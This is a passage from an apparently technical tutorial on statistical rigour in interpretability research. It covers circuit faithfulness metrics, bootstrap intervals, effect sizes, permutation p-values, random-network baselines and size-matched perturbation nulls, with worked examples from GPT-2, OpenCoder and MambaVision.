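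### The 87% faithfulness of the name-prompt circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported that their circuit for the name prompts recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, and calculated the 87% as a ratio of averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that several seemingly minor choices change this figure.

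Dividing separately for each prompt gave substantially higher percentages. The formula above implies that the circuit recovers a larger share on prompts where the full model's logit difference is small. This is consistent with the outliers that Miller and colleagues found, some in the tens of thousands of percent.

The order of the names also affects faithfulness. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the order is ABBA, where A is the correct answer. Starting with "When John and Mary" makes it BABA. Faithfulness was consistently higher on BABA prompts, so the published figure depends on the proportion of each.

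Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the replacement averages. The original experiment used about seven per sentence template. An average over $n$ prompts differs from the true mean by a random error with variance $V/n$, where $V$ is the variance of the component's output. If outputs vary similarly on the test prompts, the expected squared change from the ablation is

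$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With one prompt this is $2V$, the same as resampling. With seven it is $1.14V$, and it approaches $V$ as $n$ grows. A mean over few prompts therefore falls between mean ablation and resampling, and resampling gave lower faithfulness in the same experiments.

A larger problem is that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%.

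Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The average is good partly because prompts where the circuit overshoots the model offset prompts where it undershoots. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the average and the worst case.

Later work suggests a reason for the gap between ABBA and BABA. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that GPT-2 small completed correctly. When grouped by similarity, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group. Head 9.9, which copies the correct name to the output, receives quite different signals in the two groups. On BABA prompts, several earlier heads mark the correct name as the second item in a pair. On ABBA prompts the correct name comes first,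 so that cue can't work, and the model uses more general cues about sentence structure.

A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions, and it means an average over both orders may mix two mechanisms. The relevant groups vary between models. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the prompt instead.

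### The worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for inputs on which a circuit behaves least like the full model. They ran published circuits with resample ablation on a million pairs of a test prompt and a replacement prompt, and recorded the KL divergence from the full model for each pair. In matched pairs, the replacement prompt has the same place and object as the test prompt (for names), or the same event and century (for years). Unmatched pairs combine any two prompts.

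| Task and pairs | Mean (nats) | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, matched | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Names, unmatched | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Year ranges, matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Year ranges, unmatched | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The matched results are the fairer test, since unmatched replacements also insert misleading information about the place and object. Even in the matched results, the worst case for the name circuit is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On one ordinary prompt ending "Jacob gave a necklace to", the full model predicts "Stephen" while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The circuit for year ranges is much more reliable, and its top answers were all valid even in its ten worst matched cases.

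The name circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that romantic contexts activate components outside the circuit. The evidence is mixed, because the dataset has only eight objects and four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball.

The maximum tends to rise as more inputs are tested, so it is only meaningful alongside the number tested. A percentile is easier to estimate. The largest of $n$ independent results is below the true 99th percentile with probability $0.99^n$, so the largest of 299 results is an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence, though it may be a very loose one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 99.5th percentile of a sample is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with the same confidence if the sample has at least 1,049 results.

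A circuit can also fail on a whole class of inputs that is too rare to affect the average much. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated the name prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the original circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 and chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. In another of the paper's test sets, the model got only 225 of 26,000 prompts wrong, so a circuit that reproduced none of these errors could still agree with the model more than 99% of the time.

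The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers of similar margin, a comparison that matters because errors are often close decisions that small disturbances can flip. Restoring selected heads at particular token positions, 63 additions in all, raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit was therefore missing parts of the model that matter mainly when the model fails.

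### Different inputs, different circuits

Variation between inputs also affects which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a connection's effect as a random variable over inputs, and the reported score as an estimate of its mean. The exact effects they measured in GPT-2 small varied widely between name prompts. They also repeated automated searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and got very different circuits. A search has to include or exclude each connection, so a small change in an average effect can change the circuit.

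Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The circuit searches covered five conditions (four word-frequency bands and a mixed control), with three independent datasets for each. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same condition shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, while two from different conditions shared 36.6%. Changing the word frequencies therefore made a detectable difference, but a much smaller one than drawing new data. The circuits also worked well across bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

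### Paired bootstrap intervals

Another sample of prompts would have given a different average effect, and a confidence interval estimates by how much. The bootstrap does this by resampling the prompts already tested. For an ablation tested on $n$ prompts:

1. Calculate the change $\Delta_i$ between the clean and ablated runs on each prompt.
2. Draw $n$ prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and average their changes.
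3. Repeat this many times, typically 10,000.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the 95% interval.

For the concentrated ablation at the start of this section, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.3 nats, because 37% of the resamples omit the damaged prompt and a few include it three or more times. For the uniform ablation, every resample gives exactly 0.1 nats. For a ratio of averages, the researcher recalculates the whole ratio in each resample, using the same prompts for the numerator and denominator.

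This bootstrap is paired because it keeps the clean and ablated results for each prompt together, which usually makes the interval much narrower. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts in both runs, the two runs have a correlation of 0.95, and the ablation lowers the average by 0.3. The standard deviation of the changes is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 - 2(0.95)(2)(2)} = 0.63$$

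With 100 prompts, the paired confidence interval for the fall is about 0.18 to 0.42. Treating the runs as separate samples would widen it to about −0.25 to 0.85, which includes zero, because the interval would then also reflect the variation between easy and hard prompts.

The resampled units have to be independent. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests each question in five episodes and resamples whole questions. If the five episodes gave nearly identical results, resampling the episodes separately would make the interval too narrow by a factor of about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2. The same problem arises for tokens from one document or for many prompts built from a few templates.

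A bootstrap can't reveal failures that the sample doesn't contain. If an ablation does serious damage on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing it. An interval around the 87% would also reflect only uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not from the choice between ablating heads and ablating connections.

### Cohen's d and statistical significance

Some papers report Cohen's d, which for paired measurements is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

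$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta_i)}{\text{SD}(\Delta_i)}$$

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports a d of 0.85 for an ablation tested on 35 images, with a bootstrap interval from 0.55 to 1.24. The average change was 0.85 times the standard deviation of the changes across images. A d value alone doesn't give the size of the change in the original units.

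Because d divides the average effect by its spread over inputs, it depends on the effect's consistency as much as its magnitude. The concentrated and uniform ablations raise the loss by the same average amount, but the concentrated one has a d of 0.1, while the uniform one has an infinite d because its changes have no spread. The table compares two more invented ablations, assuming normally distributed effects.

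| Mean fall in logit difference | Standard deviation of falls | d | Prompts where the logit difference falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 69% |

The ablation with the higher d has an effect 200 times smaller, but in the same direction on almost every prompt, and ranking components by d would put that ablation's component first.

The rule of thumb that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large is also unreliable here. It comes from behavioural research, where researchers often use d to compare separate groups of people and divide by the spread between individuals. In the bootstrap example, dividing the fall of 0.3 by the spread between prompts gives a d of 0.15, while dividing by the spread of the changes gives 0.47. A report should state which spread it uses and give the mean change in its original units.

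Statistical significance depends on d and the number of inputs. The usual test statistic is $t = d\sqrt{n}$, and an effect is significant at the 5% level when $t$ exceeds about 1.96. This requires roughly $(1.96/d)^2$ independent inputs. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.001 nats on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 0.01 and about 38,000 inputs are enough. With a million inputs, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.0008 to 0.0012 nats. The effect would then be almost certainly real, but the ablation raises perplexity by only 0.1%.

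In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, adding the connections found for only one frequency band to those common to all conditions improved accuracy slightly more on that band than on the others. This advantage was significant in all five models (d between 0.16 and 0.51), but it was only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with a general improvement of 12 to 76 points. It was no longer significant with mean ablation, so it may come from the replacement values rather than from specialised computation.

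Measuring a component's effect precisely also doesn't show whether the component stands out from others. When Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a copying task, the rankings of their effects on two separate sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.974. The ranking would be just as reproducible if every effect were a hundred times smaller. A confidence interval shows how precisely an effect has been measured, but to judge whether the effect is large, we have to compare it with the effects of other interventions.

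## Why a single number needs a reference distribution

Suppose ablating one attention head raises a model's loss by 0.05 nats, with a narrow confidence interval over inputs. If ablating any one of the other 11 heads in the layer raises the loss by about 0.001 nats, this head has about 50 times the usual effect. If ablating any one of the others raises the loss by about 0.06 nats, this head has slightly less than the usual effect. We can't tell which case applies from the 0.05 nats alone.

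The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers usually ablate a component to support a comparative claim. "This head does the copying" implies that removing most other heads would harm copying less.
2. Almost any change to a trained network does some damage. Even zeroing random heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score on average.
3. The amount of general damage depends on the model, the layer, the replacement value, the text and the number of components removed, and nobody can predict it reliably without running the interventions.
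4. An effect therefore supports the comparative claim only if it is larger than the effects of comparable interventions, which someone has to measure.

Nats have an absolute meaning, since an increase of 0.05 nats raises perplexity by 5.1% whatever the other heads do. That measures the total damage, which is all an engineer needs to know to decide whether to delete the head. But it doesn't support the claim that this head is special, because that claim compares the head with the others.

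An ordinary effect can still be important. If ablating any one head in the layer raises the loss by 0.06 nats, the heads may all be important, and the comparison only removes the reason for singling one out.

A reference can also change how we interpret a null result. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied a model of gene activity and ranked its heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. Ablating up to 50 of the top-ranked heads didn't significantly lower the model's score, but ablating random heads did, so the top-ranked heads seem to matter less than average. Without the random ablations, the null result could have meant that the model has plenty of spare heads.

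### The permutation p-value

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Decide which interventions would be comparable if the component were nothing special, and draw $B$ of them at random.
2. Run them on the same inputs as the original intervention, with the same kind of replacement value and the same metric.
3. Count the $b$ draws whose effect is at least as large as the original one.
4. Report the raw effect, the range of the reference effects, and

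$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If the component were another draw from the reference, its effect would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being in the top $b+1$ would be $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corresponding formula for permutation tests is exact when the draws are all distinct and exclude the original. If the draws can repeat, the formula slightly overstates $p$.

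Many researchers use $b/B$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this is dangerous with many tests. If a study tests 30,000 genes against 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will get a $p$ of exactly zero even if none has a real effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove these, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. In a model with 147,000 neurons, about 147 neurons would get a $p$ of zero in the same way.

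With $B$ draws, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so a test with few draws can't give strong evidence. The layer in the opening example has only 11 other heads. Even if all of them have smaller effects, $p$ is 1/12, or about 0.083, which adds no information beyond the head's rank of first out of 12.

Testing many components requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so $m$ tests need at least $20m - 1$ draws each before any result can pass:

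| Draws | Smallest possible $p$ | Most tests that allow a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | none |
| 19 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 500 |

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately would take 2,879 draws per head.

Some recent papers use only five random draws. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) zeroed 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that have counterparts in GPT-2, and compared the rise in perplexity with the rise from zeroing each of five random sets from the same layers. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used the results from five random orderings of heads as a descriptive band. Five draws can show that a very large effect is unusual, but they cannot give a $p$ below 1/6, and they give little idea of how large the rare random effects are.

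The test also fails if researchers choose components and test them on the same data. Suppose the measured effects of 144 heads are pure noise. The five largest will average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the average of five random heads has a standard deviation of 0.45 on the same scale. The selected heads would beat almost every random set even though none of them has a real effect. Selecting on one set of prompts and testing on another avoids this.

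### The reference sets the question

Different references test different claims:

| Reference | What an unusually large effect suggests |
|---|---|
| Random components from the whole network | The component matters more than an arbitrary one |
| Random components from the same layers | Its layer alone doesn't explain the effect |
| Random circuits of equal size | The choice of connections matters, and not only their number |
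| Components outside the circuit | The circuit contains the more important parts |
| The same analysis on a network with random weights | The result depends on what the network learned |

Huang compared two reference distributions on a task that repeats a sequence of four words. Huang selected the five heads of GPT-2 small with the largest effects on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Zeroing a single one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. No set in either reference distribution reached 0.412, so $p$ was 1/1,001 for both.

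Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers. The random sets could include the selected heads, which account for about half of the random sets' 0.029 average. Huang left the selected heads out of the same-layer reference, but its average is still higher, so part of a head's effect on this task comes from its layer.

These draws took no extra model runs, because Huang had already ablated every head and only had to average the results. Averaging works for the mean effect of single ablations, but measuring the effect of removing five heads together would need a new run for each set, since one head can compensate for the loss of another.

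An effect larger than both references doesn't show that the heads are specific to copying. To test that, Huang subtracted each set's effect on arithmetic questions from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for the average random set, with a $p$ of 0.078. In a larger repeat it fell to 0.056 nats, with a $p$ of 0.274. The heads matter more for copying than random heads do, but some of this may be general damage. Arithmetic is also an awkward control task, because GPT-2 small answered none of the questions correctly before the ablations.

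The reference should remove as much of the network as the original intervention. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted every direction from which a linear classifier could read a task variable, such as how many brackets are open. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 3%. But in small models trained to track brackets, random deletions also did damage once they removed more than 32 of the 128 dimensions, so a comparison with smaller random subspaces would have overstated the result.

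### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied this reasoning to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that writes a program into a transformer's weights, so their correct circuits are known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The circuits for the name prompts and for year ranges are in GPT-2 small, and those for induction and for completing Python docstrings are in much smaller models.

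Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each score better than the other on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the model's scores have no statistical relationship to its original scores.
- **Minimality:** every connection matters more than a useless one would. To get a reference for "useless", Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new connections. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times.

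| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstrings | fail | fail | unclear |
| Name prompts | fail | fail | fail |
| Year ranges | fail | fail | fail |

The four discovered circuits scored better than the full model on 3% to 24% of inputs, far from half. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. It is listed as a pass in the paper's main text but as a fail in an appendix, where fewer than half of its connections are reported to differ significantly from the reference.

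Passing equivalence or independence only means the test found no significant violation. A test with little data will often miss real violations, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often theirs do. The induction circuit's pass on independence, with a $p$ of 0.669, is therefore weak evidence that removing the circuit removes everything relevant. Shi and colleagues also calculated $p$ for the independence test as $b/B$, which gave 0.000 for the year-range circuit. Adding one to both $b$ and $B$ probably wouldn't change whether that circuit passes.

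Their other two tests compare each discovered circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit has to do significantly better than 90% of random circuits would, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100. In the first test, a circuit does better if it is more faithful to the full model. The name and year-range circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of them.

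Beating random circuits is easier than it sounds. If a task needs 50 particular connections, and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it has all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most random circuits therefore lack at least one connection the task needs, so beating them shows that a circuit contains the right connections but not that it is complete or free of useless ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections and half of the year-range circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

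A circuit passes the second test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model and could overlap with it. Whether its effect counted as unusual therefore depended on the reference distribution.

The replacement values mattered too. Overwriting all of GPT-2 small with activations from a counterfactual prompt did less damage on both tasks than overwriting the circuit alone, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

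### The same analysis on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran very many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have used saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches to get plausible explanations from networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so an analysis that finds as much in it as in the trained network gives no evidence about learning.

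The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate $p$ from the results. The paper demonstrates this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Each experiment used 100 randomised networks:

- **Sentiment of film reviews:** Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did much better than guessing. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in the randomised networks.
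- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the randomised networks.
- **Coordinates of places:** Probes on the token embeddings of Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved it slightly, and by the end of the network they were clearly above the reference.

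Despite the sentiment result, BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment, because words like "terrible" are informative in themselves and much of that information survives random layers. It is right to compare with guessing when testing whether the information is present, and with a randomised network when testing whether training added to it.

A milder version of this test randomises only part of an analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Without the random version for comparison, the trained autoencoders' interpretability score of 0.90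 might look like good evidence of meaningful features.

For a plain ablation, a fully random network is usually too weak a reference. It can't complete the name prompts, so an ablation has no behaviour to damage, and almost any effect in the trained network will be larger. Random networks are more useful for testing methods that search for an explanation, because a flexible enough search can succeed on almost anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists less drastic options, such as randomising one block, rotating the activations or using a partly trained checkpoint. It calls passing such tests a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same network could all pass.

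### Neurons for Python constructs

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026) combines these considerations in an ablation. Wilam looked for the neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code, that respond to particular Python constructs, such as the `for` loop. For each construct, Wilam selected the 5% of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons whose response to the construct most exceeded their response to other uses of the same word. For 16 constructs, Python's grammar requires a particular token at some point, so removing the right neurons should raise the loss on that token.

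Wilam zeroed each construct's 7,373 neurons at three points in training and compared the increase in loss with the increase from zeroing random sets of the same size. The medians below use 200 random sets, and the last column uses 320.

| Training tokens | Median increase beyond the random average (nats) | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
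| 4 billion | 0.06 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

If the selected neurons were no different from random ones, their effect would exceed a typical random effect on 12 or more of 16 constructs about 4% of the time, and on 14 or more about 0.2% of the time. Counts this high support the claim that the selected neurons generally matter, but they don't show which constructs the neurons matter for.

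In the last column, a construct that exceeds all 320 random sets has a $p$ of 1/321, or 0.003115. The corrected threshold for 16 constructs is 0.05/16, or 0.003125, so such a construct only just passes. With 319 draws, its $p$ would have been exactly at the threshold, and with the 200 draws used for the medians, no construct could have passed.

Wilam used the Holm correction, which starts at the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes it each time a construct passes. After eight constructs have passed, the ninth passes only if its $p$ is below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. A construct matched by a single random set would have a $p$ of 2/321, or 0.00623, and would just pass. Only eight passed at the later two checkpoints, so at least two random sets must have matched each of the others.

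A construct could exceed 318 of the 320 random sets and still fail, so the eight failures are not evidence that those neurons do nothing. The eight successes also don't show that the neurons are specific to their constructs. The neurons selected for the `for` loop, for instance, tend to be neurons that Wilam also selected for many other constructs, and a random set contains fewer of these widely used neurons. Comparing each set with the sets for other constructs would test specificity better, and perturbations matched in norm would test whether the selected neurons matter only because their activations are large.

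The result also applies only to the checkpoint at which Wilam selected the neurons. In a companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) removed the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens from the model at the end of training. Their effect was indistinguishable from that of a random set, even though the neurons selected at the end had a larger effect than ever. Without the random sets, a reader could easily have taken the loss increase from removing the old neurons as evidence that they still did the same job.

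### Long tails and z-scores

Many papers summarise a comparison with a z-score, the distance from the reference average in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\text{effect} - \text{mean of reference effects}}{\text{standard deviation of reference effects}}$$

The number of draws limits how small $p$ can be but not how extreme a z-score can be, so a z-score can seem more informative when the reference is small. However, converting it to a probability assumes that the reference effects are roughly normally distributed, and the effects of random ablations often aren't.

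In OpenCoder, a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model depends on heavily, and these sets did far more damage than the rest. At the later two checkpoints, the standard deviation of the random effects kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, because larger samples included more of these rare cases. The standard deviation never became stable enough to use as a unit, so Wilam reported differences from the random average in nats and used ranks for the tests.

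A z-score can be very misleading here, as an invented example shows. Suppose most random sets raise the loss by about 0.01 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but one in 160 contains a critical neuron and raises it by 5 nats. The component under study raises it by 0.5 nats.

| 320 random sets | Mean | Standard deviation | z | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None with a critical neuron | 0.010 | 0.005 | 98 | 0.003 |
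| Two with a critical neuron | 0.041 | 0.393 | 1.2 | 0.009 |

Two unusual draws reduce the z-score from 98 to 1.2, which would normally count as no evidence. The component still has a larger effect than 318 of the 320 random sets, and $p$ barely changes. A smaller sample makes the opposite error more likely. A researcher who drew only 100 sets would have a 53% chance of seeing no critical neuron, and would then report a z-score near 98 without knowing that a random set can do ten times as much damage as the component.

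Critical neurons of this kind exist. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, out of about 1.2 million, that stay highly active across very different prompts. The paper counts each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. Zeroing all 90 reduced the model's accuracy to zero on four benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Zeroing 90 random neurons lowered its general-knowledge score only from 71.3% to 70.6%. A random set of 90 has about a 1 in 150 chance of including even one of the critical neurons, so a reference distribution built from 100 random sets would often include none of them.

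Removing random neurons isn't always harmless, though. In Qwen3-8B, Ji and colleagues found 126 such neurons, and zeroing the same number of random ones cut the score on a mathematics benchmark from 94.2% to 63.8% while leaving general knowledge unchanged. Testing the random neurons on general knowledge and the 126 neurons on mathematics would have greatly overstated the importance of the 126.

A z-score is safer when the reference effects have no long tail, but it can still exaggerate an effect. In the experiment with place coordinates, the last layers of the trained network were about 25 standard deviations above the randomised networks, partly because the randomised networks gave very similar results, so even a modest improvement is many standard deviations. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest $p$ the data can support is 1/101. The share of variation explained shows the size of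 the improvement more clearly than the z-score does.

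## Random perturbations of matched size

Ablating a component may do more damage than ablating others only because its output is large, or because the network is sensitive to changes at that location. Comparing it with randomly chosen components doesn't rule this out, since their outputs may be smaller or enter where the network is less sensitive. A size-matched null is a perturbation with the same norm (length) and location as the one the ablation causes, but unrelated to what the component computed. It measures how much damage any perturbation of that size would do there.

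### Building the null

Suppose a block outputs the vector $x$, and mean ablation replaces it with the average output $\bar{x}$. This adds the perturbation $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. The control takes five steps:

1. Calculate $\Delta$ for every input and position.
2. Choose a random order for the channels, which are the individual entries of the vector, and rearrange every $\Delta$ in that order.
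3. Add the rearranged $\Delta$ to the block's original output and run the rest of the network.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the damage.
5. Subtract this average from the damage done by the real ablation.

The content effect is the damage from the ablation minus the damage from shuffled perturbations of the same size. If the ablation lowers accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and the shuffled perturbations lower it by 1.5, the content effect is +0.5 points. A negative value means that the ablation does less damage than a typical shuffled perturbation.

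Shuffling the entries of $\Delta = (3, 0, -1, 2)$ might give $(-1, 2, 3, 0)$, which has the same length. Randomly flipping channel signs, which might give $(-3, 0, -1, -2)$, also preserves the length and keeps each channel's magnitude in place. Using the same shuffle for all inputs preserves the angles between their perturbations, so if the ablation pushes two images in similar directions, the shuffled perturbations do too.

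### Single blocks in MambaVision

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* applied this control in November 2026 to three sizes of MambaVision, an image classifier. MambaVision's later stages contain two kinds of mixers, which are blocks that combine information from different parts of the image. Attention mixers work as they do in a transformer, while Mamba mixers process the parts of the image in sequence. The study also tested DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers that use only attention. It ran each ablation and ten shuffles per block on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

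| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Average content effect | Largest content effect | Blocks with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | +0.19 | 1 of 12 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | −0.33 | 2 of 12 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | +0.13 | 1 of 15 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | −1.25 | 8 of 12 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | −8.75 | 7 of 12 |

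In MambaVision-T, the smallest version, the shuffled perturbations did nearly the same damage as the real ablations, block by block (rank correlation 0.83). The 90% interval for the average content effect is −0.044 to +0.016 points.

Ablating L2B4, the first attention mixer, lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block in this model. That drop alone, which is all an ordinary ablation study would measure, does not show that L2B4 is the most important block, because shuffled perturbations at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Ablating L2B4 also changes the residual stream more than ablating any other block, by about 30% of the stream's length. Accuracy is also more sensitive to changes at some places than at others. Ablating one attention mixer and ablating one Mamba mixer each changed the stream by about 19%, but the first lowered accuracy by 0.58 points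 and the second by 0.08 points. Within each stage of MambaVision, the attention mixers come after all the Mamba mixers, so it is unclear whether this difference in sensitivity comes from the type of block or from its depth.

The control can detect a content effect when one exists. Ablating the second layer of DeiT-Small lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 5.4 for random perturbations of matched size, a content effect of +4.2. The largest positive effect in Swin-T was +1.0. However, the average effect for DeiT-Small is close to zero, because its positive effects nearly cancel the −8.75 in its first layer. The small average for MambaVision-T is therefore weak evidence on its own that its blocks have little content effect. Stronger evidence is that no single block in that model had an effect above 0.19 points.

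Even this holds only for clean images. On images with added noise, ablating the first Mamba mixer did 4.1 points more damage than its nulls, but at L2B4 the nulls did 4.0 points more. The difference between ablation and nulls averaged just +0.24 points over all blocks.

### Testing for equivalence

An effect that isn't significantly different from zero may still be large if the measurement is noisy. Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They choose a margin around zero that is too small to matter and check that the effect's entire 90% confidence interval lies within it. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

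The MambaVision study used a margin of ±0.10 points, which the researchers set after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the runs with ten. They justified it partly by the variation between shuffles. For a typical block of MambaVision-T, the most and least damaging of the ten shuffles differed by 0.17 points. A content effect below 0.10 is smaller than that difference between two equally valid nulls.

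MambaVision-T passes easily. MambaVision-B also passes, even though its interval, +0.016 to +0.058, excludes zero. But the margin is hard to justify for this model, because its average damage per block is only 0.11 points and an effect just inside the margin could account for nearly all of it.

### Content share

The content share avoids this problem by scaling content effects by damage:

$$\text{content share} = \left(\frac{\sum_b \max(0,\; C_b^2 - \sigma_b^2)}{\sum_b D_b^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

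$C_b$ is the estimated content effect of block $b$, $\sigma_b^2$ is the sampling variance of that estimate, and $D_b$ is the damage from the real ablation. Squaring makes random errors positive, so the formula subtracts $\sigma_b^2$ to avoid counting noise as content. The share is 0 when the nulls do as much damage as the real ablation in every block, and 1 when the content effects are as large as the damage.

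| Model | Content share, accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.42 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.46 |
| Swin-T | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.26 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.94 |

Swin-T had much larger content effects than MambaVision in percentage points, but the two models' effects were similar relative to the damage from removing a block. Removing any one MambaVision block did little damage, and a random perturbation of the same size would cause most of it. The study therefore doesn't show that MambaVision's blocks lack content of their own.

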